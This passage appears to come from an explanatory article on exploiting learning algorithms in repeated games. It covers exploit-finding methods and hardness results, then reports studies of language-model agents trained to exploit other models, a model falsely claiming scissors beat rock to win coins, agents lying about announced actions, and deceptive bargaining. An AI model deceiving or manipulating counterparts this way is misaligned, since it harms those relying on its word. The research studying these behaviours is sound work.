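The exact calculation for such a learner must track the order of the last m actions, because the oldest one drops out of memory each round. Its running time is proportional to kᵐ⁺²·n·T. With three actions, there are 59,049 possible histories of length 10 and about 7 × 10²³ of length 50.

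For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues have a method that guarantees at least half of the highest possible total, provided no payoff is negative:

1. Divide the game into blocks of m rounds.
2. Find the sequence of two blocks that earns the most in its second block, whatever it earns in its first.
3. Repeat this sequence for the whole game. Also try a version that starts one block later, after the most profitable opening block, and use whichever earns more.

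This works because the best sequence for the whole game earns at least half its total in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks. The learner's behaviour in any block depends only on that block and the one before it, so the repeated sequence earns at least as much in every second block as the best sequence does there. The blocks in between serve as preparation and can't reduce the total, because no payoff is negative.

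For each block, the second step needs only the counts of the actions still in memory. With three actions and a memory of 50 rounds, there are about 3.5 million combinations of these counts. The running time is polynomial in m for a fixed number of actions. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether a similarly fast method can guarantee more than half.

With this guarantee, a designer knows that an ideal deceiver earns at most twice as much as the sequence the method finds. The limit can be too loose to help because it applies to the deceiver's whole payoff rather than to its bonus. In the coin game with a memory of three, adding 1 to the deceiver's payoffs makes them non-negative. Honest play then earns 1 a round and alternating earns 2. A method guaranteed to find only half of the best total could therefore return a sequence that earns no more than honest play, even though the learner is as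 exploitable as it could be.

If the memory is short and the game is long, the designer can get a more accurate result by drawing a graph with a node for every possible memory and an arrow for every action the deceiver could take next, labelled with its payoff. Richard Karp's standard algorithm then finds the loop with the highest average payoff. In the coin game, the graph has eight nodes, and the best loop alternates between Heads–Tails–Heads and Tails–Heads–Tails. Repeating the best loop loses at most about 3kᵐ + m rounds' worth of payoff compared with the best sequence, which is 27 rounds' worth here, however long the game lasts.

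### When the deceiver does not know the rule

A designer might keep the learning rule secret. Ahmadi and colleagues tested how much this helps by considering a deceiver who knows only that the rule is on some list and that the learner remembers m rounds.

If the listed rules are all deterministic, the deceiver can find the learner's rule by elimination. It repeatedly plays m actions to which at least two of the remaining rules would respond differently, eliminating at least one rule each time. This takes at most about m rounds per rule. If the rules are randomized, a single response may give little evidence about which one the learner uses, so the deceiver uses a bandit algorithm instead. It prepares the best two-block sequence against each listed rule, and the algorithm chooses among these sequences.

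With payoffs between 0 and 1, a deceiver using this method earns at least half of the best possible total, minus a term of order √(F·m·T) + m, where F is the number of rules on the list. The proof assumes that the deceiver has a blank action that pays both players 0 and can clear the learner's memory. For ten rules and a memory of five rounds, this term is about 0.23 a round in a game of 1,000 rounds and 0.007 in a game of a million, ignoring constants. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence in a long game if the deceiver can guess which rules the designer might have used.

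### Hard to optimize, easy to exploit

When the deceiver has many actions, its best sequence can be hard to compute. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that against follow-the-leader, it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction of the best total, even 1%. It is also NP-hard to come within T^α of the best total for any α below 1. Both results apply even in zero-sum games.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to make each of n variables true or false so that every condition on a list holds. The deceiver sets one variable in each of the first n rounds. In the last round it can collect a large prize, but only if the learner plays an action called Done. The learner also has one action for each variable and one for each condition. With three variables, a correct solution gives Done a total of −3 and every other action −4 or less, so the learner plays Done. If the deceiver has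 set a variable twice, that variable's action has a total of at least −2, and if a condition fails, its action has a total of 0. The learner avoids Done in either case, so the deceiver gets the prize only by solving the puzzle. The prize can be so large that everything else is worth a negligible fraction of it.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves a similar result for multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always keep the deceiver's shortfall below some constant amount per round. The constant may be tiny, though. The proof relies on the difficulty of guaranteeing a route within about 0.2% of the shortest in a version of the travelling salesman problem where every distance is 1 or 2. The result therefore does not rule out an efficient deceiver who gets most of what is available.

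Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to every deterministic mean-based rule whose tolerance shrinks fast enough, and showed that the deceiver can't avoid the difficulty by playing mixed actions. They also found that the problem becomes easy in zero-sum games if the learner has no external regret. The deceiver only has to play its best reply to the learner's current mix in each round. This earns at least the value of the game per round, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other sequence could earn.

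None of this makes a learner safe, because a deceiver needs only a profitable sequence, not the best one. In the coin game, anyone could find one by alternating. The proofs also use games in which the number of actions grows with the length of play, and dynamic programming is fast when there are few actions. Assos and colleagues list other cases with known efficient methods, including games with two actions per player against multiplicative weights, learners with short memories, and many auctions and contracts.

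The difficulty is a greater problem for the designer. Finding a profitable sequence proves that the learner is vulnerable, but a weak search can miss one that exists. In a large game, an upper limit on the deceiver's earnings usually has to come from a theorem, such as the one for learners with low swap regret.

### The bonus in random games

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against follow-the-leader in games whose payoffs were drawn uniformly at random from −1 to 1. Each result is an average over 500 games. One set of experiments varied the number of actions in 25-round games, and the other varied the number of rounds in games with three actions.

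The bonus stayed small in general games but was much larger in zero-sum games, where it also rose with the number of actions. The suggested explanation is that having more actions makes it more likely that a deceiver who can predict the learner's next action has a very profitable reply. In general games, extra actions also create more outcomes that suit both players, and honest play can often reach these. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

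These results depend heavily on the learner. Follow-the-leader is completely predictable, which hurts it especially when the players' interests are opposed. Against a learner with no external regret, the bonus per round tends to zero as play continues in a zero-sum game, but not in some general games. The comparison between the two kinds of game might therefore reverse for a better learner.

### Training a deceiver against a language model

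A language model's behaviour doesn't follow a simple formula that a dynamic program could use, so a tester can instead train a second model to earn as much as possible against the first. An ideal deceiver could earn at least as much as the second model does.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, did this with two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the victim, adjusted its behaviour after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff. The other adjusted only after five such games, so its training rewarded it for influencing what the victim learned. The table compares their average payoffs per round after training with those of pairs in which both copies were ordinary learners.

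| Game | Two ordinary learners | Deceiver | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The victim made elementary mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it kept cooperating with a partner that nearly always defected, when it could have earned about 1 a round by defecting too. In matching pennies, it could have earned about 0 by always playing heads or always playing tails. Its external regret was therefore close to 1 a round in both games, and a standard no-regret algorithm would have avoided most of the loss in a long game. In a stag hunt, where the players do best by coordinating, the same training method helped both players, raising each one's average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

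*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models in a game that involves conversation. Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. Both hands become public before the next round, so each player can check what the other said about their hand.

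The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model started earning more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano was also exploitable, though the researchers ran that test only once.

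They then trained a more robust player using Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help the other player when the learner has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player when the learner has done worse. Against greedy opponents, the resulting players averaged 26.2 a round to the opponents' 30.0, while players trained simply to maximize the joint payoff got 17.5 to the opponents' 50.6. New opponents trained to exploit the robust players learned to cooperate instead, though a stronger deceiver might still find a weakness. The training is also unreliable, since two of the eight runs produced greedy players.

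### Language models that deceive without special training

Models also mislead each other without being trained to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. How often they acted differently from what they had announced depended mainly on the game. Claude, for example, never did this in one game but did it 62% of the time in another.

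The clearest losses came in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. Each player always does better by ordering an expensive meal, but everyone does better if all order cheap meals than if all order expensive ones. A single Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered expensive ones. It averaged 0.82 a round among four GPT agents and 0.02 among four Claude agents. Always ordering an expensive meal would have earned it about 2. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the agents rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. Letting the Llama agent hear all the other announcements before making its own increased its losses.

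When GPT and Claude agents played together, they lied about 90% of the time at first, but neither acted on the other's promises. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing their expensive orders. Their payoffs were 2 a round throughout, so lying gained them nothing.

The number of lies is therefore a poor measure of the harm. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over grocery prices, and in some trials only one side knew the other's limit. The informed agents were often misleading, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, yet the uninformed side got 58–70% of the gains from trade. The uninformed side tended to open with more aggressive offers, and the informed side conceded too much. The agents had no memory of earlier bargains, so these results don't show what would happen in a repeated game.

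Training for profit made the deception more effective. After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by 45% of the gains from trade when it knew the seller's limit, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Without such training, models seem to fake their type only occasionally. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers who wanted large quantities pretended to want less in an average of 13.8% of their turns.

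A language model may also identify a deceiver but fail to act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. A deal needed four votes, so all four honest agents had to support it. After each negotiation, the agents rated one another, and only these ratings carried over to the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the ratings, the agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points.
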